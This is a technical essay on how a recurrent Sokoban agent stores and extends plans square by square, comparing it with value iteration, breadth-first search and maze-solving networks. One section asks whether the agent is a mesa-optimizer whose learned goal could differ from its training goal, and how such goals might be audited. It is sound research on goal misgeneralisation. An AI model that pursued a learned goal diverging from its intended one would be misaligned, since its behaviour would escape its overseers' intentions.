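The channel list suggests that plans may extend at different speeds in different directions. All three layers have dedicated box-right and box-left channels, but the middle layer has no box-up channel and the last layer has no box-down channel. With these channels alone, vertical plans would gain two squares per tick and horizontal plans three. Channels that combine several directions may make up for the missing ones. Comparing how fast plans extend in a level and in a copy rotated by 90 degrees would test this.

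Taufeeque and colleagues report that plans in the 20 × 20 level extended seven to ten squares from both the box and the target "within the first four steps". They may have meant four ticks, because the picture they cite comes from step 1, tick 0, which is the fourth tick of the level. In that case the plan advanced about two squares per tick, including the encoder's head start of a few squares. If they meant four game steps, it advanced less than one square per tick. Both rates are below the maximum of three squares per tick.

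On ordinary hard levels, plans grow much more slowly. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues counted the squares for which a probe decoded a planned box move. The count rose by 2.03 squares per game step while the agent was pacing and by 1.37 at matching times when it wasn't. These figures are the average net change in the whole plan, with erased squares subtracted from added ones. They also exclude much of the initial growth whenever the agent begins to pace after the first few ticks, so they are poor estimates of how fast a wavefront moves along an open corridor.

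A recurrent network can spread this work over several game steps because it keeps its unfinished plan. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban agents built from convolutional LSTM layers, with and without memory between steps, under roughly equal computing budgets per step. Agents with memory performed best with two to four layers, while those without it benefited from more. With a small budget, the best agent with memory used four layers and earned more reward than the best one without, which used eight. These results are consistent with a plan that grows from step to step, although they don't show that these agents use the same kernels.

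### Plans that fade on larger boards

If the same kernels apply at every square, a plan should be able to grow to any length. Testing this requires boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones the network trained on, and therefore the replacement readout described earlier. To turn that readout's predictions for separate squares into a single move, Taufeeque and colleagues combined the average prediction, the maximum and the share of squares with a positive prediction. They trained this combination on 3,000 levels to match the original readout.

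This replacement has 135 weights, compared with about 800,000 in the original readout, and was 77.9% accurate on medium levels of the usual size. Because it makes some mistakes, a failure on a large board does not prove that the plan was bad. With it, the agent still solved some levels with three to four times the area and box count of its training levels.

The path channels provide more direct evidence of what goes wrong. The network solves the backtracking level at 20 × 20 but fails when the level is scaled up to 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. On the 40 × 40 board, Taufeeque and colleagues saw activations weaken the further the plan extended from its starting point, and the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. They attribute this to training on 10 × 10 boards, where a box and its target are never very far apart, so the weights only had to be strong enough for short distances.

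The plan also depends on these weights to persist over time. The layers' outputs carry most of the plan, since holding the gates for old memory at their average at the start of each step lowered the solve rate by only 2.7%. The recurrent weights therefore have to copy the plan again at every tick. If each copy is slightly weaker than the last, distant parts of the plan fade.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the recurrent weights, which connect the layers' outputs to the next update, by 1.2 without retraining the network. The original network had failed on zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15. The modified network could solve them on boards up to 25 × 25, and could solve the backtracking level up to 40 × 40. Its plans still faded on much larger boards.

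A larger factor, 1.4, gave worse results. The plan for the 40 × 40 backtracking level got stuck in a loop and could not backtrack to other paths. Activations elsewhere on the board changed rapidly and seemingly at random.

A simple calculation shows why the useful range might be narrow. Suppose each square receives 80% of the activation of the square before it. After 12 squares, 7% of the original activation is left. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share to 96%, which leaves 61% after 12 squares and 9% after 60. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so the activation would grow almost fourfold over 12 squares if the gates didn't limit it. Plans that strengthen as they spread are hard to erase, which could explain why the network failed to backtrack. The 80% is an assumption, and the real network has many interacting kernels and gates.

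The scaling result is good evidence for the diagnosis, since a longer-lasting plan was enough to solve levels that extra thinking time had not solved. But it does not isolate plan extension, because the scaling changed all recurrent weights, including those for stopping signals and winner-take-all inhibition. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well. Perhaps the other channels also need stronger signals on a large board, or perhaps extension and stopping have to stay in balance.

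### Gaps in the account

Erasing a failed segment requires a negative signal at the point of failure. In the backtracking level, a wall supplies this signal. Its source is less clear when a route is physically open but a bad choice, as in the level where Bush and colleagues saw the network abandon a short corridor because the box would have blocked the agent's way. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of the unlabelled channels act as heuristics.

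They also list behaviour that the mechanism doesn't explain:

- The path channels contain a route for each box, but nothing found so far determines when the agent switches from one box to another.
- Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses, even when this doesn't lead to a better solution.
- Plans tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of exploring every direction, but only if the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The distance is about the same as the one at which plans fade, so the two may have a common cause.

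Taufeeque and colleagues tried several standard methods for analysing networks without much success. One was to write out the mechanism as an explicit graph of causes and effects, which would have let them test the whole account against the network at once. Researchers have traced many of the DRC's steps to particular weights, but they have no program built from those steps that predicts the agent's moves. For the Bansal maze network, by contrast, a short dead-end filling program reproduced 98.8% of the network's answers, but little was known about the network's internal steps.

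## How the Sokoban mechanism compares with value iteration

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the DRC with a classical planner, describing the plan-extension kernels as a transition model and the path channels' activations as analogous to a value function. The path channels assign a number to each pair of square and direction, so their closest textbook match is a Q function, which scores every action in every state. Value iteration computes a Q function with a short formula, and a similar formula summarises how the path channels change, so we can compare the two term by term.

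### The two updates

Suppose for now that a level has one box and that the box can slide by itself, so a state is just the box's square. Let s + a be the square next to s in direction a. The Bellman backup for a Q function is then

$$Q'_a(s) = R_a(s) + \gamma \max_b Q_b(s+a)$$

The new score for moving right from s is the reward for that move plus the discounted best score on the square to the right.

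The earlier formula for a box-right channel left out turns and the competition between directions. With both included, a simplified update for the activation p of direction a at square s is

$$p'_a(s) = w_0\,p_a(s) + w_b\,p_a(s+a) + w_f\,p_a(s-a) + w_t\sum_{b\perp a}\big[p_b(s+a)+p_b(s-b)\big] - w_c\sum_{b\neq a}p_b(s) + e_a(s)$$

All the weights w are positive. As before, w₀ preserves what is already on the square, w_b copies backwards from the next square, and w_f copies forwards from the previous one. The weight w_t handles turns, with b running over the two directions perpendicular to a, and w_c sets how strongly other directions inhibit this one. The term e is again the input from the encoder and the entity channels. The formula is still simplified and leaves out the LSTM's gates.

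| Bellman backup | Plan-extension update | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the scores at s + a | Reads the activations at s + a, through w_b and w_t | Close |
| Takes the largest of them | Adds them up, while inhibition weakens all but one | Partial |
| Multiplies by the discount γ | Multiplies by w_b or w_t | Unclear |
| Adds the reward | Adds e, which is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles | Partial, with no visible cost per step |
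| Replaces the old score | Keeps part of the old activation, through w₀ | Minor difference |
| No such term | Copies forwards from the previous square, through w_f and w_t | None |
| No such term | Subtracts the other directions at s, through w_c | None |

The difference over w₀ is minor because value iteration also works if each update moves a score only part of the way to its new value. It then takes longer but ends with the same scores.

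### Where the updates agree

In a straight corridor that leads to a target, the plan-extension update is the same as value iteration's Bellman backup, with w_b as the discount, if w_b is the only nonzero weight and e is 1 for the push onto the target and 0 elsewhere.

The shift from s + a to s makes the kernels a transition model. A box-right kernel that reads from one square to the right encodes the rule that a push to the right moves a box one square. Taufeeque and colleagues found averaged kernels of this shape in the original network and in four others they trained from different random seeds.

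They also count the stopping signals as part of the transition model, because they keep impossible moves out of the plan. A basic value iteration network handles walls similarly, by subtracting a value at wall squares instead of changing the kernel. The DRC's gates could block a move outright, since they multiply the new input and can be close to zero at chosen squares.

Negative scores spread from obstacles in both procedures, but not equally far. Suppose a square has two onward routes, one with a score of 0.8 and the other with a score of −1 because it runs into a wall. A value iteration backup takes the maximum, 0.8, and so ignores the wall. If the network gave each direction a weight of 0.5 and added them, it would get −0.1, a negative score despite the good route.

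Inhibition can prevent this, and it also brings the sum closer to a maximum. If "down" has an activation of 0.9 at a square and inhibition has reduced the other three directions to zero, the sum of all four is 0.9, the same as the largest. The network can therefore approximate a maximum with addition and subtraction. The result favours straight routes because turn kernels are weaker than linear ones. A value iteration backup has no such preference unless turning reduces the reward.

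### Where the updates differ

Value iteration scores every square from which a box could reach the target, and the scores don't depend on where the box is. A finished plan in the path channels marks only the squares that the box will cross, and it changes with the box's position, because the forward kernels start from the box. In an open room with one box and one target, a Q function would have useful scores on every square, while the box plan would be a single line.

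The forward kernels also carry negative signals from the box towards the target, which value iteration never does. If something prevents the box from leaving its square, such a signal could erase the plan all the way to the target. Under value iteration, the squares near the target would keep their high scores, because a box on one of them would still be close to the target.

Some channels represent more than the chosen plan. The entry for L1H25 in the informal channel notes includes "all-possible-paths-leading-to-targets" and describes the channel as "probably doing search" in the first steps. L0H15 has a positive field around each target. Such maps would look more like value maps than a finished plan does, but the notes don't include measurements of how the activations vary with distance.

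Inhibition is the clearest difference from a value iteration backup. In value iteration, an action keeps its score even if it isn't chosen, and two equally good actions keep equal scores. In the level with two equally good routes, "down" and "right" have the same true value on the box's square, but the network ends with "down" active and "right" suppressed. The final activations in the short-term channels therefore resemble a policy and are not Q values, even on a different scale. They record the chosen action at each square but not how good the alternatives were.

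This competition appears early in training, rather than being added late to a network that first learned something like value iteration. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the weights between short-term box channels in copies of the network saved during training. For the first 10 million game steps, these weights were near zero and, if anything, the directions slightly supported one another. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, each direction supported itself and inhibited the others. The weights then grew, but the pattern stayed the same. Most of the networks trained from other seeds also show this pattern.

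Long-term channels are better candidates for a Q function because they do not take part in the inhibition. They can represent a move that isn't currently winning, as a Q function must.

### The authors' qualifications

Taufeeque and colleagues base their analogy on what the activations do. Positive and negative information accumulates in the activations along a route, and the route with the strongest activations survives. Any specialised heuristic can influence the plan by adding to or subtracting from a route's activations. The analogy can therefore hold even if the activation values are not expected rewards.

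They also qualify it in several ways. The network considers each box separately instead of representing the whole position as one state. Each layer has its own version of the plan and its own values. They describe the value of a plan as "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment", meaning that no single number holds the plan's score. This distinguishes the DRC from a search program that stores one score per plan, but not from value iteration, whose scores also depend on one another and converge together.

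The paper's most important qualification is that the values in the path channels "do not capture plan length at all". In its list of the components of search algorithms, a value function chooses between plans once the search ends. A* bases this choice on the actual length of each path, a number the DRC lacks.

The readout's estimate of future reward is a separate value function. Taufeeque and colleagues think it comes from counting active squares in the path channels, and if so, it reflects the penalty for each step. But the estimate is there to help train the network. The readout computes it after the plan has formed and doesn't feed it back to the recurrent layers, so it can't help choose between routes.

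### A long route against a short one

If the path channels held values that included a penalty for each step, the network would prefer the shorter of two working routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two routes from a box to a target, a left one of 13 squares and a right one of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting hidden state but left the last few squares before the target blank for the network to fill in.

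| Squares missing on the 13-square route | Squares missing on the 7-square route | Route the network chose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

When two squares were missing from each route, both routes reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation and suppressed the shorter one. When one more square was missing from the longer route, the shorter one won.

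Value iteration would choose the shorter route in both cases. Suppose this is the last box, so delivering it earns 1 point for the target and 10 for finishing the level, and each square takes one step. Without discounting, the short route earns 11 − 0.7 = 10.3 points and the long route 11 − 1.3 = 9.7. With the training discount of 0.97 per step, the totals are about 8.5 and 6.5. Walking between pushes could change these figures, but without discounting, the short route would score lower only if it required more than six extra steps of walking, and a turn like the one in the small level takes two.

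The board was the same in both runs, but the network's choice of route depended on how much of each route was already present in its starting state. An observer who saw only the board could not predict that choice. Discounted value iteration, by contrast, reaches the same values whatever values it starts from.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network selects the plan closer to completion, not the shorter plan. In ordinary play, these are usually the same plan. Plans grow by one square per convolution, so a shorter route tends to connect first, and inhibition then removes the competing routes. If both ends of each route grew at full speed, a 7-square route would connect after four updates and a 13-square route after seven, a difference of three updates, or one tick.

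A race of this kind is closer to breadth-first search, which also finds the shortest route without comparing lengths because the shortest route arrives first, than to a comparison of values. The race and value iteration give different answers when the number of squares pushed is a poor measure of the total number of steps. For example, if each turn adds two steps of walking, a route with seven pushes and three turns takes 13 steps, while a route with eight pushes and one turn takes 10. Value iteration that counts walking steps would choose the second, but a pure race over squares would choose the first. The weaker turn kernels might partly correct for this by slowing or weakening routes with many turns.

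The experiment is strong evidence that a fixed preference for short routes does not control the choice, but it used only one level and a handmade hidden state. The longer route was on the left in both runs, so differences in strength between the direction channels could have decided the first run. Testing a mirror image of the level would show whether they did. The second run shows that any such advantage was too small to make up for a delay of one square.

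However, according to the channel notes, removing L1H9, a combined path channel that seems to hold alternative routes, made solutions slightly longer on some levels. The channel may therefore help the network find short solutions, though possibly by keeping a good alternative available rather than by measuring length.

### Fading without discounting

Taufeeque and colleagues find that plan length does not affect the values in the path channels. They also find that activations on a 40 × 40 board weaken the further a plan extends from its starting point. A discounted value also weakens with distance, so the two findings seem to conflict. They don't discuss this, and what follows is inference from their results.

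Plans fade with distance from both the box and the target, whereas discounted values fall only with distance from the target. The fading is probably also much steeper than the training discount. On the large board, plans could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. If about 5% of the activation remains after 12 squares, each square passes on about 78% of what it receives. A discount of 0.97 per push would leave 69% after 12 pushes.

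Small losses may not show on a board of the training size. An LSTM's outputs can't exceed 1, so the signal for a strong plan may stay close to that limit for several squares even if each copy is slightly weaker than the last. Beyond some distance, the signal would become too weak to produce the next copy, and the plan would stop growing. This would reconcile the two findings, because route length would make no difference on small boards but would suddenly matter on large ones.

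Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 helped the network solve larger levels, as we would expect if fading limits how far the network can plan. If fading instead reflected a preference for early rewards, reducing it would mainly change which routes the agent chose.

The experiment with two routes cannot rule out a mild discount, though. The researchers had written in 11 squares of the longer route and 5 of the shorter one, so much of the fading that normally builds up as the network extends a route may never have occurred. The notes also describe one long-term channel, L1H15, whose activations are higher towards the target. A discounted value would produce this pattern, but so would a plan that started at the target and faded as it grew. Measuring activations along straight corridors of different lengths, on boards of the training size, would show whether they fall by a constant factor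 per square.

### Values belong to whole positions

So far the comparison has treated a box as if it could slide by itself. In Sokoban, the value of a push depends on where the agent and all the other boxes are, as the small level shows.

```
# O # #
# P # #
K Q # #
L R S T
```

Suppose K is a wall and the box is on R. If the agent stands on L, it can push the box right twice to finish the level. If it stands on Q, the wall and the box keep it from ever reaching L, so it can't finish the level. "Right" on R is therefore worth almost 11 points in the first case and nothing in the second, so no single number for that square and direction can be correct in both.

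A state in Sokoban includes the locations of the agent and all the boxes. On an open 8 × 8 floor, there are 635,376 ways to place four identical boxes, and the agent can stand on any of the 60 remaining squares, which gives about 38 million states. Full value iteration would update a value for each state at every step. The 20 box-movement channels hold only 1,280 numbers for the same floor, which is fewer than the 4,032 states possible with a single box.

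The network doesn't need correct values for all these positions at once, because it sees one board at a time and can recompute its maps from the new board after every move. But a plan also passes through future positions, and a map with one number per square and direction can't describe each of those separately. At best, its numbers could be exact values for a simplified problem, such as one in which each box slides by itself and the other boxes are fixed obstacles.

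Complexity theory also gives a reason to expect this limit. Sokoban on boards of any size is PSPACE-complete, so researchers don't expect any fast algorithm to solve every level. Value iteration over single squares is fast, because with a fixed target and a penalty for every move, it needs no more sweeps than there are squares. It is therefore unlikely to give the right answer for every Sokoban level.

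The DRC partly makes up for the simplification with separate channels for the agent's route, long-term channels for squares that need a second move later, and unlabelled channels that may hold heuristics about boxes getting stuck. None of these has a counterpart in value iteration over squares. They may help explain why the DRC did so much better at Sokoban than a value iteration network.

### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

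Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it is itself an optimizer. They call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion for selecting models the base objective, which for the DRC is expected discounted reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion the model uses to choose between its own options. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search through options or score them.

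*Pacing outside the box*, the post that announced the open-source replication of the DRC, called the network a mesa-optimizer and proposed it as a test case for studying how learned goals differ from training goals. In the later work on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They add "agentic" to distinguish the DRC from language-model-style networks that, according to earlier work, fit a linear regression to the examples in their input. They cite as evidence the DRC's planning process and its learned value function, which they say differs from the training reward only in benign ways, such as ignoring the per-step penalty.

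Taufeeque and colleagues do not always put it so strongly. The title of their ICLR 2026 paper mentions planning but neither search nor a value function. In their slides, they write that they can identify "sort of a value function", and directly below that they call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. They also define search in the slides as considering many plans and picking the best one by some criterion.

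Good evidence supports the first half of that definition. The path channels can hold two complete routes at once, and weights between the channels remove one of them. It is still uncertain whether the network compares the routes using an objective.

#### Extra time could just be extra depth

A commenter on *Pacing outside the box* asked what shows that the network uses extra time to search rather than to extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The post's main evidence is that 82% of the agent's cycles in the middle of a level disappeared when the network got the same number of thinking steps, but a network that only needed more layers would behave the same way.

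Later results support the commenter's point that time can replace depth. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (September 2026) examined two new Sokoban agents, one with two layers and one with four, using the kind of probe that Bush and colleagues had used. At first the probes found more of the planned agent moves in the four-layer agent. The two-layer agent caught up over the next few game steps, and the two agents performed almost equally well.

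A deep network can carry out a search in its layers, so depth and search are not alternatives. The mechanism is better evidence of search than the benefit of extra time is. In the backtracking level, the network extended one route to a wall, then abandoned it and found another. It stopped doing so when the researchers removed the negative signal at the wall. This behavior is hard to describe as feature extraction alone. It shows that the network generates and rejects candidate routes, which is at least part of search.

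#### What the objective would be

Hubinger and colleagues require an objective that the system represents explicitly. Taufeeque and colleagues offer the path-channel activations as this representation, but the argument risks being circular. If the value of a plan is its activation, and the plan with the highest activation wins, then the network maximizes value by definition. The same would be true of any network with mutual inhibition, including one that chose routes at random. Hubinger and colleagues warn against similar reasoning, by which a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

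The claim avoids circularity to the extent that activations track something outside themselves, and they do, since routes gain support when they connect to a target and lose it when they hit a wall. The network therefore has a criterion of success, roughly "this box can get to a target", but it does not seem to measure how good a successful route is.

Another commenter on the post doubted that the network would behave as a utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest score on some fixed scale. The experiment with the 13-square route supports this doubt, because no fixed ranking of the two routes can explain why the network preferred the long one in one run and the short one in the other. A ranking that also depends on how much of each route is already complete would fit, but that describes the state of the computation, not the agent's goal.

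An optimizer doesn't have to find the best option, however. Many search programs stop at the first plan that works. If a plan scores 1 when it gets a box to a target and 0 when it doesn't, a system that searches until it finds a 1 is selecting options that score high on an objective. The DRC fits this description reasonably well. This is a weaker claim than saying that the DRC has learned a value function, and whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer depends on how explicit the objective has to be. The case for calling the dead-end-filling maze network an optimizer is even weaker, since it never proposes a route.

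#### Whether the learned goal differs from the training goal

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate how a learned goal can differ from the training goal with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to reach red things instead, and the difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

In the DRC, "take the first route that connects" could correspond to "reach red things". During training, it leads to nearly the same choices as "take the route with the fewest moves". But the test that separated these two rules changed the network's hidden state, not the level. A closer parallel would be an ordinary level, played from a normal start, where the first route to connect clearly takes more moves. Levels with many turns would be a good place to look for one. The failures on large boards are not examples of a different goal, because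 the plan fades before it reaches any target.

Taufeeque and colleagues hope that, if language-model agents turn out to search internally, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct those agents' goals. In the DRC, the natural place to try this is the channels that mark targets. Researchers could activate those channels at an empty floor square and silence them at the real target. If plans then grew towards the empty square and the agent pushed a box there, the network would have a goal that researchers can edit separately from its planning. The encoder also sends target positions directly to the path channels, so the experiment would have to change that signal as well.

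## How much of the spreading comes from the architecture

The value iteration networks, the Bansal maze network and the DRC had different tasks and training signals, yet they all spread information across a grid in waves. They also all apply small convolutions repeatedly, which leaves few other ways to connect distant squares. Some of the resemblance therefore comes from their design rather than from what they learned.

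### A cellular automaton with a learned rule

In Nayfeh's maze-solving cellular automaton, every cell follows the same rule about its neighbours, and a programmer wrote that rule. A recurrent convolutional network has the same form, except that training sets the rule. One iteration is

$$h_{t+1}(s) = F\big(h_t(N_r(s)),\; x(N_r(s))\big)$$

where h_t(s) is the list of numbers that square s holds after t iterations, x is the board and F is the learned rule. N_r(s) is the patch of squares within distance r of s, where r is the reach and a diagonal step counts as one.

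After one iteration, the numbers at s depend only on the board within r squares. Each further iteration extends this distance by r, so after t iterations only squares within rt of s can have affected it. On a board wider than that, any solver of this kind has to relay information from square to square.

The formula also applies the same rule, F, at every square and every iteration. Because F doesn't vary between squares, moving the whole board two squares to the right moves the network's state with it, except near the edges. Local spreading and a uniform rule are both built into the architecture, so finding either in such a network is not evidence of what it learned.

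The architecture limits how fast information travels, but it hardly limits what the network does with that information. Even with a single channel of zeros and ones and a three-by-three patch, there are 512 possible patches and so 2⁵¹² possible rules, or about 10¹⁵⁴. One of them is Conway's Game of Life, which can simulate any computer if the board is large enough.

The architecture does not make signals follow corridors. A kernel covers walls as well as floor, so a signal passes through walls unless the weights prevent it. Value passed through walls this way in the basic value iteration networks. If a signal goes around walls instead, the network has learned to make it do so.

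The speed limit also doesn't explain slow spreading on small boards, as the Bansal network's iteration counts showed. In the DRC, every square of the 8 × 8 playing area can influence every other within one game step, yet plans often take several steps to form. We would expect this if the network copies moves along a winding route one square at a time, but that would be a property of its weights rather than its architecture.

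A uniform rule can also treat directions differently. A convolution has separate weights for the left and right neighbours, so the DRC had to learn a plan-extension kernel for each of the four directions. It learned all four because Sokoban's rules are the same in every direction, a symmetry that convolutions don't impose.

### Breadth-first search, written by hand and learned

Earle and colleagues made the best controlled comparison. They wrote breadth-first search into a convolutional layer by hand, then trained the same kind of layer to find shortest paths. The hand-written version is the network described earlier, with two floods and an age channel.

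For the learned version, Earle and colleagues generated 10,000 mazes of 16 × 16 squares by placing walls and floor at random. The networks had to mark the shortest path, which was about nine squares long on average. Random placement usually leaves loops and open areas, so filling dead ends would not have been enough to find the shortest path.

In the trained networks, activation spread from both the start and the goal, as in the hand-written network, but it weakened gradually with distance instead of staying at 1. Activation then grew on the squares connecting the start and goal and faded on the others. The hand-written network needs an age channel to recover the path, whereas the trained networks seem to find it by strengthening the activation along it.

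The fading looks a little like discounted value, though a value map would spread only from the goal. The evidence is thin, since Earle and colleagues describe only a few plotted runs, and their descriptions differ. In one caption, the network first activates every open square and then prunes those off the path, which sounds more like an elimination method. In either case, the network learned something other than the exact breadth-first search that its architecture can implement.

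The learned rule also depended on the training mazes. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly altered mazes at random and kept those on which the network performed worst, which lengthened the average training path from 9 to about 24 squares. For a network with 128 channels, the share of 16 × 16 test paths marked perfectly rose from 97.6% to 99.3%. Accuracy on 32 × 32 mazes rose from 90.1% to 97.2%, on a scale where a blank answer scores 0.

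### Being able to represent an algorithm is not enough

Earle and colleagues also trained two other designs. A graph convolutional network passes messages between neighbouring open squares but treats all neighbours alike, so it can't distinguish left from right. A dense network connects every square to every other through a bottleneck of 256 numbers. The table shows the better configuration of each design, with standard deviations over five training runs.

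| Network | Weights | 16 × 16 test paths marked perfectly | Accuracy on 32 × 32 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 86,400 | 96.3% ± 0.5 | 84.8% ± 6.7 |
| Graph convolutional | 66,560 | 41.1% ± 23.0 | 43.9% ± 27.1 |
| Dense | 16.3 million | 2.7% ± 0.2 | 0% |

The graph network's result is the most surprising. It did much worse than the convolutional network, even though its built-in symmetry leaves it less to learn and breadth-first search doesn't depend on which neighbour a signal came from. Earle and colleagues note that their hand-written flood would be easy to adapt to the graph network. They suggest that the learned method may depend on where a signal came from. They also say that most of the graph networks had not finished learning, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

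The dense network is a poor test of locality because it differs from the others in several ways at once, including having a bottleneck and not applying the same rule to every square. Its number of weights also suggests that its layers are sized for 16 × 16 mazes, so the zero in the last column probably means only that it can't take larger mazes as input.

Another comparison removes weight sharing between layers. The network still has small kernels and must spread information locally, but it can follow a different rule at every step. The published averages are hard to interpret because many have standard deviations above 40 points. Those figures are almost exactly what would result if some runs succeeded and the rest output nothing useful. For example, four runs at 98% and one at 0% have a mean of 78.4% and a standard deviation of 43.8 points.

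On this reading, 14 of 20 runs succeeded with shared weights and 17 of 20 without. Successful runs of both kinds did about equally well on 16 × 16 mazes. On 32 × 32 mazes, the average accuracy of successful runs ranged from about 82% to 92% with sharing and from 59% to 85% without, depending on the number of channels. Sharing thus seems to help networks extrapolate to larger mazes, but they don't need it to find short paths in mazes of the training size.

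### Feed-forward networks of equal depth

Schwarzschild and colleagues made a similar comparison on mazes without loops. Their feed-forward networks matched the recurrent ones layer for layer, except that each block had its own weights. Both kinds solved more than 97% of new 9 × 9 mazes. The table gives their accuracy on 13 × 13 mazes, with ordinary and with dilated (more widely spaced) kernels.

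| Layers | Recurrent, ordinary | Feed-forward, ordinary | Recurrent, dilated | Feed-forward, dilated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.7% | 7.9% | 33.6% | 19.7% |
| 24 | 14.0% | 12.4% | 40.5% | 21.6% |
| 28 | 20.0% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 24.2% |
| 32 | – | – | 40.6% | 25.8% |
| 36 | 23.0% | 17.7% | 50.5% | 26.5% |
| 44 | 29.7% | 22.5% | – | – |

The recurrent networks led by two to seven points with ordinary kernels and by 10 to 24 with dilated kernels. A 13 × 13 maze is 26 pixels wide, so a 20-layer network with ordinary kernels cannot carry a signal from one side to the other. This short reach held back both kinds of network, and the benefit of a shared rule became clearer once dilation extended their reach.

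Making feed-forward networks much deeper did not let them match recurrent networks on longer strings, at least for parities. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers on 32-bit strings. All of them fitted the training data and were deep enough for signals to cross a longer string easily, but the best result was 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings. Recurrent networks given extra iterations exceeded 90% on longer strings. Repeating one rule therefore extends a network's reach and also favours rules that remain useful when applied again.

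FF-Net, the 30-layer non-recurrent network that Knutson and colleagues trained, has 8.89 million weights, according to their table of models. That is about 11 times as many as the Bansal architecture and 6.5 times as many as IT-Net, although in their text they say it has roughly ten times as many as IT-Net.

FF-Net is a more useful baseline on small mazes than on large ones. If its kernels are three pixels wide, like those of the Bansal network, information can travel at most 30 pixels, while a 29 × 29 maze is 58 pixels wide. It would then have to fail on many large mazes, even if its layers correctly carried out the first steps of a working algorithm.

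### Sokoban agents without recurrence

A residual network is a feed-forward network with skip connections around its layers. Guez and colleagues found that the DRC learned Sokoban much faster than the other designs they tried, including a residual network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a residual network as a baseline in their earlier study. A residual network has no memory between game steps, so it must work out its plan again for every move, and extra thinking steps on an unchanged board can't help it.

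Taufeeque and colleagues report that a network that neither repeats the same weights nor remembers its earlier plans still represents a plan, and that changing this plan affects the network's behaviour. Storing a plan square by square therefore requires neither feature.

The residual network is still convolutional, though. It keeps a set of numbers for each square, which makes it natural to store a box's next move at the square the box will leave. The probes also looked for information in this form. The comparison therefore shows that such a plan doesn't require recurrence, but leaves open whether it requires convolution. It also doesn't show how the residual network builds the plan, and the later study of kernels by Taufeeque and colleagues covers only DRC networks.

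### Ways around the speed limit

The DRC differs from a pure cellular automaton in three ways. Its pooling connection lets a change in one corner affect the opposite corner at the next tick. The network also receives an extra channel that marks the edge of the board, and its readout has separate weights for every square.

Earle and colleagues also wrote a depth-first search by hand, which shows what a global signal like pooling makes possible. A marker moves one square at a time, trying down, right, up and left in that order, and a stack stores the open squares the marker passes by. When the marker gets stuck, the maximum of its channel over the whole board drops to 0. The network then takes a minimum over the board to find the square most recently added to the stack, and the search jumps there.

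Both of these operations cover the whole board, which a small kernel can't do in one step. A purely local rule could still do depth-first search by making the marker retrace its path, but this would take longer. The architecture makes some algorithms easier to implement than others, and a flood that spreads in all directions at once is among the easiest.

In learned networks, pooling matters most when the task requires comparing distant parts of the board. Earle and colleagues trained networks to find a maze's diameter, the longest of all the shortest paths between two squares. With 128 channels, accuracy on 32 × 32 mazes was 56.3% with pooling and −9.9% without it, which is worse than a blank answer. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 and 12 points respectively.

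The DRC seems to make more modest use of pooling. Pooling's best-understood role is to broadcast the next move to the whole board, and the evidence for plan extension concerns ordinary kernels. Pooling could also signal to distant squares that a box still lacks a route, but researchers have not tested this.

Dilated kernels let information spread farther in each layer, but there is still a maximum distance per layer. Because these kernels skip the squares in between, the wavefront can leave gaps.

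Attention removes the limit. In an attention layer, each square takes a weighted average of information from all the others, with weights that depend on what the squares contain. Information can therefore get from the goal to the start in a single layer. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, two small recurrent networks from 2025, use attention on mazes. They repeat a block of layers many times, as the Bansal network does, but their design doesn't require information to pass through the squares between the goal and the start.

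Networks of this kind are therefore a good test of the architectural explanation. If their answers spread along the corridors from the goal, or inward from the dead ends, the cause would have to be the task and the training. If the whole path emerged at once, the waves in convolutional networks would look more like a product of limited reach. A gradual improvement in accuracy wouldn't show which explanation is right, because an answer can improve everywhere at once. The order in which individual squares settle would be more informative.

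### What appears during training

An untrained DRC has the same layers, kernel sizes and pooling as a trained one, so anything that develops during training can't come from the architecture alone. The best-documented example is the mutual inhibition between planned directions.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked it in saved copies of the network with a score built from two averages. One is the strength of the weights from each direction's channels to themselves (self), and the other is the strength of the weights between different directions (cross):

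$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

The score was about −1 for the first 10 million of two billion game steps and reached +1 at about 19 million. The paper calls this the point when the full winner-take-all structure has emerged.

The score equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small the two numbers are. Weights of 0.001 and −0.001 would score the same as the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. The early score of −1 is equally uninformative, because both averages were close to zero then. The signs were right by 19 million steps, but the score doesn't show when the weights became strong enough to make the network choose between routes.

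Still, the signs changed early and stayed that way, which is unlikely to be chance. The timing also fits Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that, in the same network, most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million training steps. A network that holds several partial routes needs a way to choose between them before more time can help it much. But many other things improve during those steps, so the order of events is only weak evidence that one caused the other.

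Taufeeque and colleagues also write that plan-extension kernels and winner-take-all kernels emerge in distinct phases, but the score measures only the connections within and between directions. It does not distinguish weights that copy a move to the next square from weights that strengthen the move on its current square. Measuring the two kinds of weight separately at each checkpoint would show whether the network learns to extend plans before it learns to choose between them.

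### Five networks with the same design

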